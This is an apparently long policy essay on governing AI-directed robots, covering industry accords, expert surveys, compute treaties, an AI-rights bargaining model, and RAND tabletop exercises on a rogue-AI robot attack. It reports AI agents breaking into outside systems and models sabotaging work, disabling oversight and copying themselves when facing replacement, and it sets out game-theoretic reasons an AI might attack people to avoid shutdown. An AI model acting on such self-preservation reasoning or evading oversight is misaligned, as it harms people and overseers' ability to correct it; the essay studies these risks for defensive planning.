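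These pauses are some evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, since OpenAI stopped work without waiting for its rivals. But the companies acted after their models had broken into or contacted outside systems, and they chose what to stop and when to restart. If the first serious incident involved a million robots, a pause afterwards would come too late to protect the people nearby.

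On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and most robot makers didn't sign it. It may still apply indirectly to some robot software, because Google and Nvidia both develop AI models for robots.

Customers could demand more than the accord does. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* examines how businesses and civil society can create incentives for safety where governments leave gaps. For example, a warehouse company could refuse to buy robots unless an independent auditor had examined the AI that directs them. Such demands work best when the buyer would bear most of the damage, which isn't true of an attack on a city.

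### What RAND's experts expected

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts which measures would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds in January and February 2025, using the Delphi method, in which panelists can revise their views between rounds in light of the group's earlier answers.

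The experts were not very optimistic about any of them. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical that most of the categories were feasible. One plausible reason is that Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, which would have made new federal rules look less likely. The experts may also have noticed practical problems as they examined the measures more closely.

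The low rating for mandatory audits already looks too pessimistic about what legislators would pass, because Illinois required them about a year and a half later. The law's passage doesn't show that the audits will work, and the first are more than a year away. The panel's doubts about Congress have held up so far, but it gave its views before the AI incidents and the election of 2026.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws. This would suit robots well, since independent researchers found the flaws in Unitree's robots. But Unitree stopped replying to the researchers, so encouraging people to report flaws isn't enough unless someone can make the company fix them.

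### International limits

A strict national law might just move dangerous development to other countries. Competition also gives each developer a reason to skip tests that would delay it. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of 272 experts, ranked competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. An international limit would help if it slowed every leading developer at once.

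The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute that anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The institute concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

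Inspectors have a chance of spotting the largest training runs because these need so many chips. If *n* chips each perform *r* useful operations per second, a training run of *C* operations takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times r}$$

A leading AI chip from 2023 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. They would also use tens of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. But 200 of the same chips could train the 7-billion-weight model in about three months and would fit in an ordinary server room. A treaty could therefore limit the most powerful AI much more reliably than the smaller models that robots carry.

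Like a limit on onboard compute, a limit on training compute would go out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller groups of chips, which would affect more ordinary businesses.

American export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The US government added it to a trade blacklist on 23 November. The government has also had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia now plans to make some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are. An arms-control inspector would need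 to know both where the chips were and what they were computing.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from the British think tank Chatham House. Its authors consider binding limits on AI close to impossible under current conditions. The United States has little reason to restrict its own industry by treaty when it could do so by domestic law. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Checking chips and electricity use from outside would be less intrusive but would reveal less about what a model can do.

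There are also objections to the aim itself. A cap on compute would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI, and a country that cheated successfully could gain a large military advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of AI. This approach needs no agreement with China, but it is mainly meant to prevent wars between states. It would do less about a misaligned AI that an American company had put in charge of American robots.

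Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis could break the deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt them quickly. For models in data centres, this approach might work even after a serious attack, because most of the chips would still be in places that inspectors could find. Controlling models already running on millions of robots would be much harder, because a new treaty wouldn't erase the copies.

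## Bargaining, legal rights and deterrence

Weak motors, off switches and regulation make it harder for an AI to attack. A few researchers have instead asked how to give an AI less reason to attack. Their proposals concern capable AI systems whose aims conflict with people's, whether or not those systems control robots. When people control the robots, as with a robot army or a fleet that someone has hijacked, the problem is the older one of bargaining with people.

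The most developed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They argue that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. These rights are meant to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein start with an AI that has aims in conflict with people's, can predict how people will react, and might win or lose a fight with them. They exclude weaker systems, which people can switch off, and systems so strong that nothing people did would matter.

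Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and the state would help the owner if the AI resisted. The AI has a reason to resist because it can't pursue its goals once it is shut down. Threatening to punish it adds no deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

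Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning it tries to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by also attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people, so each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

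The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on debatable assumptions, especially that a surprise attack has a high payoff. If good defences cut the AI's payoff from a surprise attack to 2,000, the AI would do better to leave people alone, as long as it expected them to leave it alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

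### How trade could change the outcome

A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could take the computing time away.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. With 2,000 trades, the game looks like this:

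| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | 6,000 / 6,000 |

Once AIs have legal rights, an AI that expects people to trade does better by trading too. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They hope that granting rights early would signal that people intend to trade.

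The amount of trust this takes depends on the value of the trade. Let *V* be the total value of trading to the AI and *p* the probability, in its estimate, that people will trade instead of attacking. Trading is the better choice when *Vp* is greater than 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means

$$p > \frac{1000}{V - 4000}$$

With 1,667 trades, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure of people's intentions. With 2,000 trades it would have to be more than 50% sure, and with 5,000 trades only about 9%.

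The trade also has to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But more trades aren't always enough. If there is a chance *d* after each trade that trading ends for good, the expected total is 3/*d*, which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if *d* is below 0.06%. At one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance a year that trading ends. An AI that saw a higher risk of being replaced would do better to attack at once, however long the trading might otherwise have gone on. At a thousand trades a day, the problem almost disappears. So the argument depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with a successful attack, which nobody knows.

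There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to robots, which don't share people's need for food and water and might be able to copy themselves. Trade has also failed to prevent wars between people, most famously in 1914, when the European powers were important trading partners.

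### What people could sell to an AI

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something useful to offer the AI. People are currently better than AI at handling physical objects, such as laundry, but Salib and Goldstein don't expect this advantage to last long.

They rely instead on comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even when one party is better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing time that it values more than their wages.

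This works only if people don't need whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion reactors, but that is speculative.

This argument would be especially weak in a world with more robots than people. Capable robots would do the physical work that people might otherwise sell. They would also use a lot of electricity, and if they could do routine repairs using their own small chips, they would take little computing time from the AI in the data centre. The bargain looks much better in the next decade or two, when robots will probably still need human technicians.

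### Other promises to AI systems

Developers could make a simpler promise to AIs that they won't destroy them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If an AI cares about its own survival, such a commitment gives it less reason to fear being switched off.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that such protections alone would prevent a conflict. In their model, people would still make the AI work mostly for them. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from a war, and people would prefer the arrangement to leaving it alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999.

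People would also be tempted to break the promise later, because they would have to give something up to keep it and would gain nothing new. Anthropic has already dropped its promise about pausing development. Although it made that promise to the public rather than to its models, an AI could reasonably take the reversal as a sign of how long such commitments last.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. That is plausible if there are many AI systems of similar strength, but less so if one system runs most of the robots. People would also give up control of compute, one of the few things they could threaten to withhold.

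Some experts worry that such rights would make an off switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that the law resolves these conflicts through due process. For an AI that controls robots, this process would have to come after the shutdown, because the robots could burn a port before a judge ruled. Officials could stop the AI immediately, preserve its weights and hold a hearing within days, much as police can arrest a suspect before a trial.

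People and AIs may also be able to rely less on trust. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which concerns deals between AI agents, considers commitments that the other side can verify and servers that both sides trust. In a similar arrangement between people and an AI, an independent body could hold the promised compute and release it as the AI does the work. But the AI would know that a government could still seize the compute.

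### Promises when power is shifting

Even sincere promises can fail if one side is becoming stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that preventive wars and some pre-emptive attacks happen because the two sides can't make credible commitments. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that this problem is especially likely between people and AI, because an AI's abilities could increase suddenly.

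Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth an average of 40% of the original resources to each side, so both would prefer to split everything evenly without fighting.

Now suppose that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. War would then be worth 72% to the AI, so it would refuse any smaller share, and people could keep at most 28%. If people foresee this, they may prefer to fight now for an expected 40%. The AI could promise not to use its new strength, but nobody could enforce that promise.

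Salib and Goldstein reply that trade creates new wealth. If trade doubled total resources by next year, people's 28% share would be worth 56% of what exists today, so waiting would be better than fighting. However, the growth would have to keep pace with the AI's power, and it might not.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, so that shifts in power are slower and easier to see. He would also design AI systems to be similar to humans and let them take part in democratic institutions. Salib and Goldstein take no strong position on whether AI systems should have political rights, but think such rights could lead to a fight over public money.

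A war might also be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but Goldstein points out that an AI may have neither, so it would have less to gain from such an agreement. An AI with robots and data centres would still have some physical property to lose, though.

### Would rights speed the loss of control?

An AI with a bank account could buy robots. Morgan Stanley forecasts that a humanoid will cost $50,000 in 2050, and at that price 10,000 of them would cost $500 million. A successful AI business might be able to afford that, and it would then own the fleet legally.

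Salib and Goldstein think rights would make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. But they argue that the same AI would attack anyway without rights, so granting them would at worst delay the conflict. They admit that people might have no hope of winning the later war.

This reply assumes that the AI would attack if it had no rights. If off switches and limits on robots could keep it under control, giving it money would add risk for little benefit. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI that needed only money to become dangerous was never under control, because it could also persuade people to help it or copy itself across the internet. That may be true of some systems, but buying robots openly is much easier than acquiring them in secret.

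They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons, nor improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and it might have to log how it uses compute and share copies of its weights. They would also deny it rights to privacy and reproduction, because AI systems that could copy themselves freely might soon outnumber people many times over. The ban on investing in weapons would not cover humanoid robots, so the law would also have to limit how many robots an AI could own or direct.

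Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. They expect that if an AI then did something terrible, people would unite to override its rights. This makes granting rights early safer for people, but it also makes the promise of rights less valuable to an AI, which might fear losing them because of something another AI did.

### Deterrence

If an AI owned property, courts could punish it with a fine without destroying it. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much the offence helped the AI escape control, because an offence such as an illegal upgrade might harm nobody at first.

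For larger threats, they suggest an off switch that needn't be reliable. Suppose it works half the time, and the AI gets nothing when it does. In the game without trade, the AI's expected payoff from a surprise attack falls from 5,000 to 2,500, which is less than the 3,000 from peace. But people can still get 5,000 by attacking first. If the AI expects them to do that, it gets 500 on average by attacking too and nothing by waiting. A switch therefore deters an attack only if the AI believes people won't use it on an AI that behaves well.

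Salib and Goldstein also sketch a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. They think this would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who do most of their everyday computing on ordinary chips. The system would deter an AI only if the AI knew about it, and the AI could then look for a way to disable it. A false alarm or a hijacker could also trigger the system and destroy an industry when no AI had taken over.

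People could also threaten to cut off electricity, which data centres and robots both need. An AI might doubt that a government would impose a blackout that also hit its own hospitals. A threat to disconnect one data centre or one fleet's chargers would be more believable, but it might be too small to deter an attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to deter states rather than AIs. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This might stop a government from building a dangerous AI, but it wouldn't deter an AI that already existed. Vermeer's (2025) RAND study of last resorts, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concentrates on electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, so it offers little guidance on whether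 threats or offers would work.

### Unstable aims, and robots with none

Bargaining and deterrence both require an AI's goals to stay roughly the same over time. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models, told that systems with different goals would replace them, made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Their theory predicts such resistance. But in some of the tests the models were pursuing goals that researchers had given them in their instructions, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI has lasting goals of its own.

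An AI's aims can also be hard to identify. In another experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a game where shields protected it from monsters. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Someone bargaining with such a system could easily misjudge its aims, and its developer might change them in the next update.

Current AI systems aren't good negotiators. One customer reportedly talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Salib and Goldstein would wait to grant AI systems rights until the systems can reliably use them to their own benefit, as the law does with contract rights for children.

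Bargaining, legal rights and deterrence wouldn't work on a hijacked robot vacuum, because it has no aims. Officials would have to deal with whoever was controlling it. A criminal might accept a ransom or fear prison, and a foreign government might fear retaliation, but only if investigators could identify the hijacker. If the hijacker were a rogue AI, it might never reveal what it wanted, so officials wouldn't know what to offer.

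## What officials did in rehearsals of a robot attack

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 RAND tabletop exercise in which a group of American officials and analysts had to respond when robots, vehicles and utilities started killing people. Nobody knew who was behind the attack, and the attacker made no demands. The exercise is probably the closest thing to a published rehearsal of a robot uprising.

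### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the department heads who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and politics had barely changed.

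In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks are under way elsewhere. The government can't tell who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, which might eventually let them make their own spare parts. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

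Smith and colleagues give the following breakdown of the players. Principals are the most senior officials, such as former deputy secretaries.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Other government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
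| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks. The fourth run was the only one in which every player had government experience, and the third had just one such player. RAND invited serving officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Its list doesn't include the departments of energy, transportation or homeland security, whose staff would know most about power stations, driverless vehicles and emergencies at home.

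### Why the attacker's identity mattered so much

In the first turn, every group argued about who had attacked, and especially about whether China was involved. The players wanted very different responses depending on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | treat the attack as an act of war, and act forcefully to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | enemy |
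| Terrorists | build a broad international coalition | desirable member |
| Rogue AI | lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | essential partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to help search the world's networks for a rogue AI.

How sure would a president have to be before choosing? Let *p* be the probability that China is responsible, *A* the cost of confronting China if it is innocent, and *B* the cost of cooperating with China if it is guilty. Confronting China is the better choice only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means

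$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If mistakenly confronting China would do nine times as much harm as mistakenly cooperating with it, the president should be at least 90% sure that China is responsible before confronting it. Nobody in the exercise estimated these harms, but the required confidence is probably high because a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive. A rogue AI might also plant evidence against China, because a conflict between the United States and China would keep them from cooperating against the AI.

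Waiting for better evidence could also let the agents take over more systems. If they doubled the number they controlled every day, they would control 128 times as many after the week between the two turns. The players also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

Some measures make sense whoever is responsible for the attack, and would not start a war with the wrong country. The players called these "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label is a little optimistic, because isolating a data centre that had not been compromised would needlessly disrupt any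 hospitals and banks that relied on it.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a different crisis. In its scenario, China exploits Americans' distrust of AI to stir up unrest, and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. Players in seven games struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. This partly supports the finding, although RAND designed both exercises.

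### Nobody knew what to switch off

All four groups in the robot exercise wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, and doubted that the government could do it. They wanted to stop only the riskiest machines, since stopping every robot, vehicle and control system in the country could itself cause a catastrophe. But they didn't know which machines were the riskiest.

A targeted shutdown would require a list of the machines in use, people at each company who could act quickly, and a way to run essential equipment by hand. Many of the robots would be imported, so officials would also have to reach manufacturers abroad. Some players pointed out that a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command, and suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups asked what could have prevented the crisis, and discussed how such switches might threaten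 security and civil rights.

The players had the same trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems before the attacker reached them, but didn't know which these were or how best to protect them. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. A list like that shows that electricity is important, but not which substations to disconnect first. Players who had run power grids might have done better, so the failure may partly reflect who took part.

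The groups were also unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Stopping delivery vehicles, for example, would protect pedestrians but might leave shops short of food within days. The players asked for estimates of such effects, which officials could prepare long before a crisis.

### Should civilians destroy the machines?

Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to avoid panic. In the second, they considered how people might defend themselves against the AI and disagreed about what the government should encourage.

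Some players thought the threat was large enough to justify a kind of civil defence in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse and wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players did not settle the question, but both groups agreed that the government would need effective public messages whichever policy it chose.

People trying to destroy hostile robots could destroy more harmless ones, which supports the sceptics' case. Suppose an attacker has hijacked 1% of 10 million robots, and people correctly identify 90% of the hostile ones but mistake 5% of the harmless ones for hostile. If people destroy every robot they suspect, they will destroy 90,000 hostile robots and 495,000 harmless ones, some of which might be delivering medicine. The case for civil defence is stronger when a robot is plainly attacking someone, because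 there is little doubt about which machine to stop.

Officials could also tell people to switch off their own robots, if they can do so safely, and to stay away from everyone else's. This would be less drastic than destroying the robots and would keep an attacker from using many household robots, but it would do little about drones or company vehicles.

### What the players asked for

Smith and colleagues collected the players' requests as seven capabilities and five "playbooks", meaning plans prepared in advance for a particular problem.

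| Request | Purpose | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown, arranged with companies | stop infected machines and protect vulnerable ones | all four |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | find the origin, tell accident from intent, and develop countermeasures | all four |
| Options to deter other states | stop them exploiting the crisis | not stated |
| Means of attacking a rogue AI | contain or destroy it | all four |
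| Secure communications | coordinate if the AI has compromised ordinary networks | one |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | restore services after an attack | all four |
| Back channel to China | coordinate against a rogue AI | all four |
| Playbook for public messages | tell people how to help | two |
| Playbook for diplomacy | arrange international cooperation quickly | all four |
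| Playbook for infrastructure shutdowns | disconnect vulnerable systems without disaster | not stated |
| Playbook for AI research during an attack | keep developing AI for cyberdefence | all four |
| Rules of engagement | guide the use of force against an AI | not stated |

The number of groups that raised a request is a poor guide to its importance. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, but almost everything else the players proposed in the second turn depended on talking to companies, allies and the public. Without secure communications, an order to shut down a fleet might never arrive, or the AI might send a false order.

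Some of the requests conflict. Isolating data centres could cut off the computers that researchers need to develop AI for cyberdefence. Deterring China would require threats, which would make it harder to keep a back channel friendly. The players' ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The more drastic ideas would damage the infrastructure that the players hoped to save.

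The request for rapid analysis would be difficult to meet. Analysts would have to capture copies of the AI and study how it behaves, but most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. The government would also depend on the owners of infected networks for information. The players were unsure whether to build a team inside government or arrange for AI companies to help. Working with companies would probably be faster and cheaper, but it could put a company in charge of investigating its own model.

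Nearly all these requests would help only after an attack had begun. None would make robots weaker or stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. This probably reflects the exercise's purpose more than the players' priorities, because RAND was looking for ways to respond to a crisis.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as it does in the second turn, so they wanted the government to build defences and write a detailed plan beforehand.

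### Rehearsals in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch has run a similar exercise with more senior players but no robots. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each of three countries. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

In the rehearsed crisis, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring one company no longer helps.

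The Europeans lost time deciding whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary security problem. Players in the robot exercise didn't have to decide this, because the scenario began with 26 deaths. A real robot attack might start less clearly, perhaps with a few dozen strange collisions that seem to be caused by a bad update. The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. For robots, the threshold might be a certain number of failures in the same model within an hour.

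They also struggled with the government's ties to the developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a firm that the state considered strategically important. A government that had subsidised a national humanoid maker would have the same reasons to delay shutting down the company's robots. The officials could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

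The Europeans made more progress on public messages than the American groups. They found specific, practical information for the people most exposed more useful than broad warnings or silence. In a robot attack, this would mean telling the owners of one model how to disconnect it, which is much safer than warning a whole country about robots.

Officials in both exercises also faced the question of how much to tell a rival. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Sharing it more widely could help contain an AI that crosses borders, but it could also show an adversary which systems are weak.

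### A workshop in Canada

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The participants discussed five possible futures for 2030, ranging from one in which AI stops improving to one with a "rogue" superintelligence that people can't control.

The workshop's summary proposes international cooperation to prevent anyone from building a rogue superintelligence, but offers no plan for what to do if someone builds one. That is reasonable if such a system would be too powerful to resist. The AI in RAND's exercise is weaker, or at least has spread less completely, so emergency plans might still matter. In both cases, governments could follow one Canadian recommendation to identify areas, such as critical infrastructure, where they may need to limit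 the use of AI to avoid critical failures.

### What happens when somebody plays China

All four groups in the robot exercise considered Chinese cooperation vital against a rogue AI. But every player represented the United States, so nobody could refuse on China's behalf.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a British-developed role-playing game about an AI race, opposing teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and choose their moves without knowing what the others will do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

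In the rehearsals, cooperation was hard to achieve, and teams often deceived each other even after making agreements. Teams regularly stole AI models and research secrets, and the victims often didn't notice until late in the game. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

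These results make the American players' hopes for Chinese help look optimistic, but they are not a forecast of what China would do. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The games were also about a race to build AI, and competing governments might still cooperate if a rogue AI attacked them both.

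Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the three people who ran the games also helped design them and wrote the paper, and that these three filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided many of the outcomes themselves during play, so the patterns they noticed may partly reflect their own expectations.

### What these exercises can and cannot show

A single tabletop exercise can reveal that a plan is missing. When experienced officials can't say how to stop one dangerous model of robot, there is probably no well-known procedure for doing so. An exercise can also show that choices that seem compatible in a written plan, such as deterring China and working with it, conflict in practice.

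RAND's exercise is much less reliable as a measure of what matters most. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players whom to blame, so attribution was bound to take up much of the discussion. Talk of shutdowns was also to be expected, because RAND gave the players courses of action to consider and the scenario has the government thinking about shutting down digital systems. The conflict between the possible responses is stronger evidence, because it came from the players' own reasoning.

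Agreement between four groups is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only half of all such groups would raise a given point, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four would raise it. RAND also recruited people who knew about or were interested in AI policy, partly through recommendations, so the groups were not random samples.

RAND has since run many more exercises, but on other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, but Robot Insurgency isn't one of the five scenarios. So most of the published evidence on how officials might handle a robot attack still comes from 50 people and eight hours of play.

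The exercise also couldn't test whether any of the proposed measures would work. No player had to find a robot maker's emergency number, send a shutdown command or run a water plant by hand, and players could ask for backup systems without finding the money for them. It would be unfair to fault the exercise for this, since it was a discussion, and Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". But a government shouldn't assume that a measure has been tested because players requested it in all four runs.

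The consultants Hurley interviewed in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* recommend setting measurable objectives before an exercise. One of them, Brian Donohue of Daylight Security, warned that an exercise without a clear aim can turn into "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". In a rehearsal of a robot attack, a useful measure might be how many minutes officials take to reach the right person at each of the ten largest robot makers.

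That would require the robot makers to take part. RAND's list of players doesn't mention any robot or AI companies, although the players considered their help essential. AI companies have been rehearsing separately. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report from October 2026, says Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI attacks banks, telecommunications, power or water. One of their concerns is how to educate Congress after a major incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. The companies would learn more about a joint response if officials took part.

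Larger exercises show that this is feasible. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 people from governments, EU bodies and industry spent two days in June responding to simulated attacks on ports and railways. In the scenario, attackers compromised port logistics and ship navigation, stopped cargo and left trains stranded at borders. This is similar to RAND's scenario for Los Angeles and Long Beach, but without the explosives. Participants tested how their organisations would keep essential services going, although the exercise did not involve hostile robots.

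Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the robot exercise with better-developed options. Some groups might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or might start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these groups with the first four could show whether identifying the attacker sooner changes what officials decide. Testing whether officials could carry out those decisions would require trying to stop real robots, perhaps one model in one city on a quiet Sunday morning.

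## Emergency plans, legal powers and contact between governments

In RAND's rehearsals, officials had to invent a response while people in the scenario were dying. An emergency plan settles most of the response beforehand, including how someone notices the problem and whom they tell, who judges how serious it is, who can declare an emergency and order machines off, what the public hears, and how everyone knows when it is over. Governments have such plans for floods and epidemics, but mostly just proposals for an AI out of control, although two incidents in 2026 tested the early steps.

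### Detecting the problem

In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that detecting such incidents relies on AI developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards with little independent checking. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

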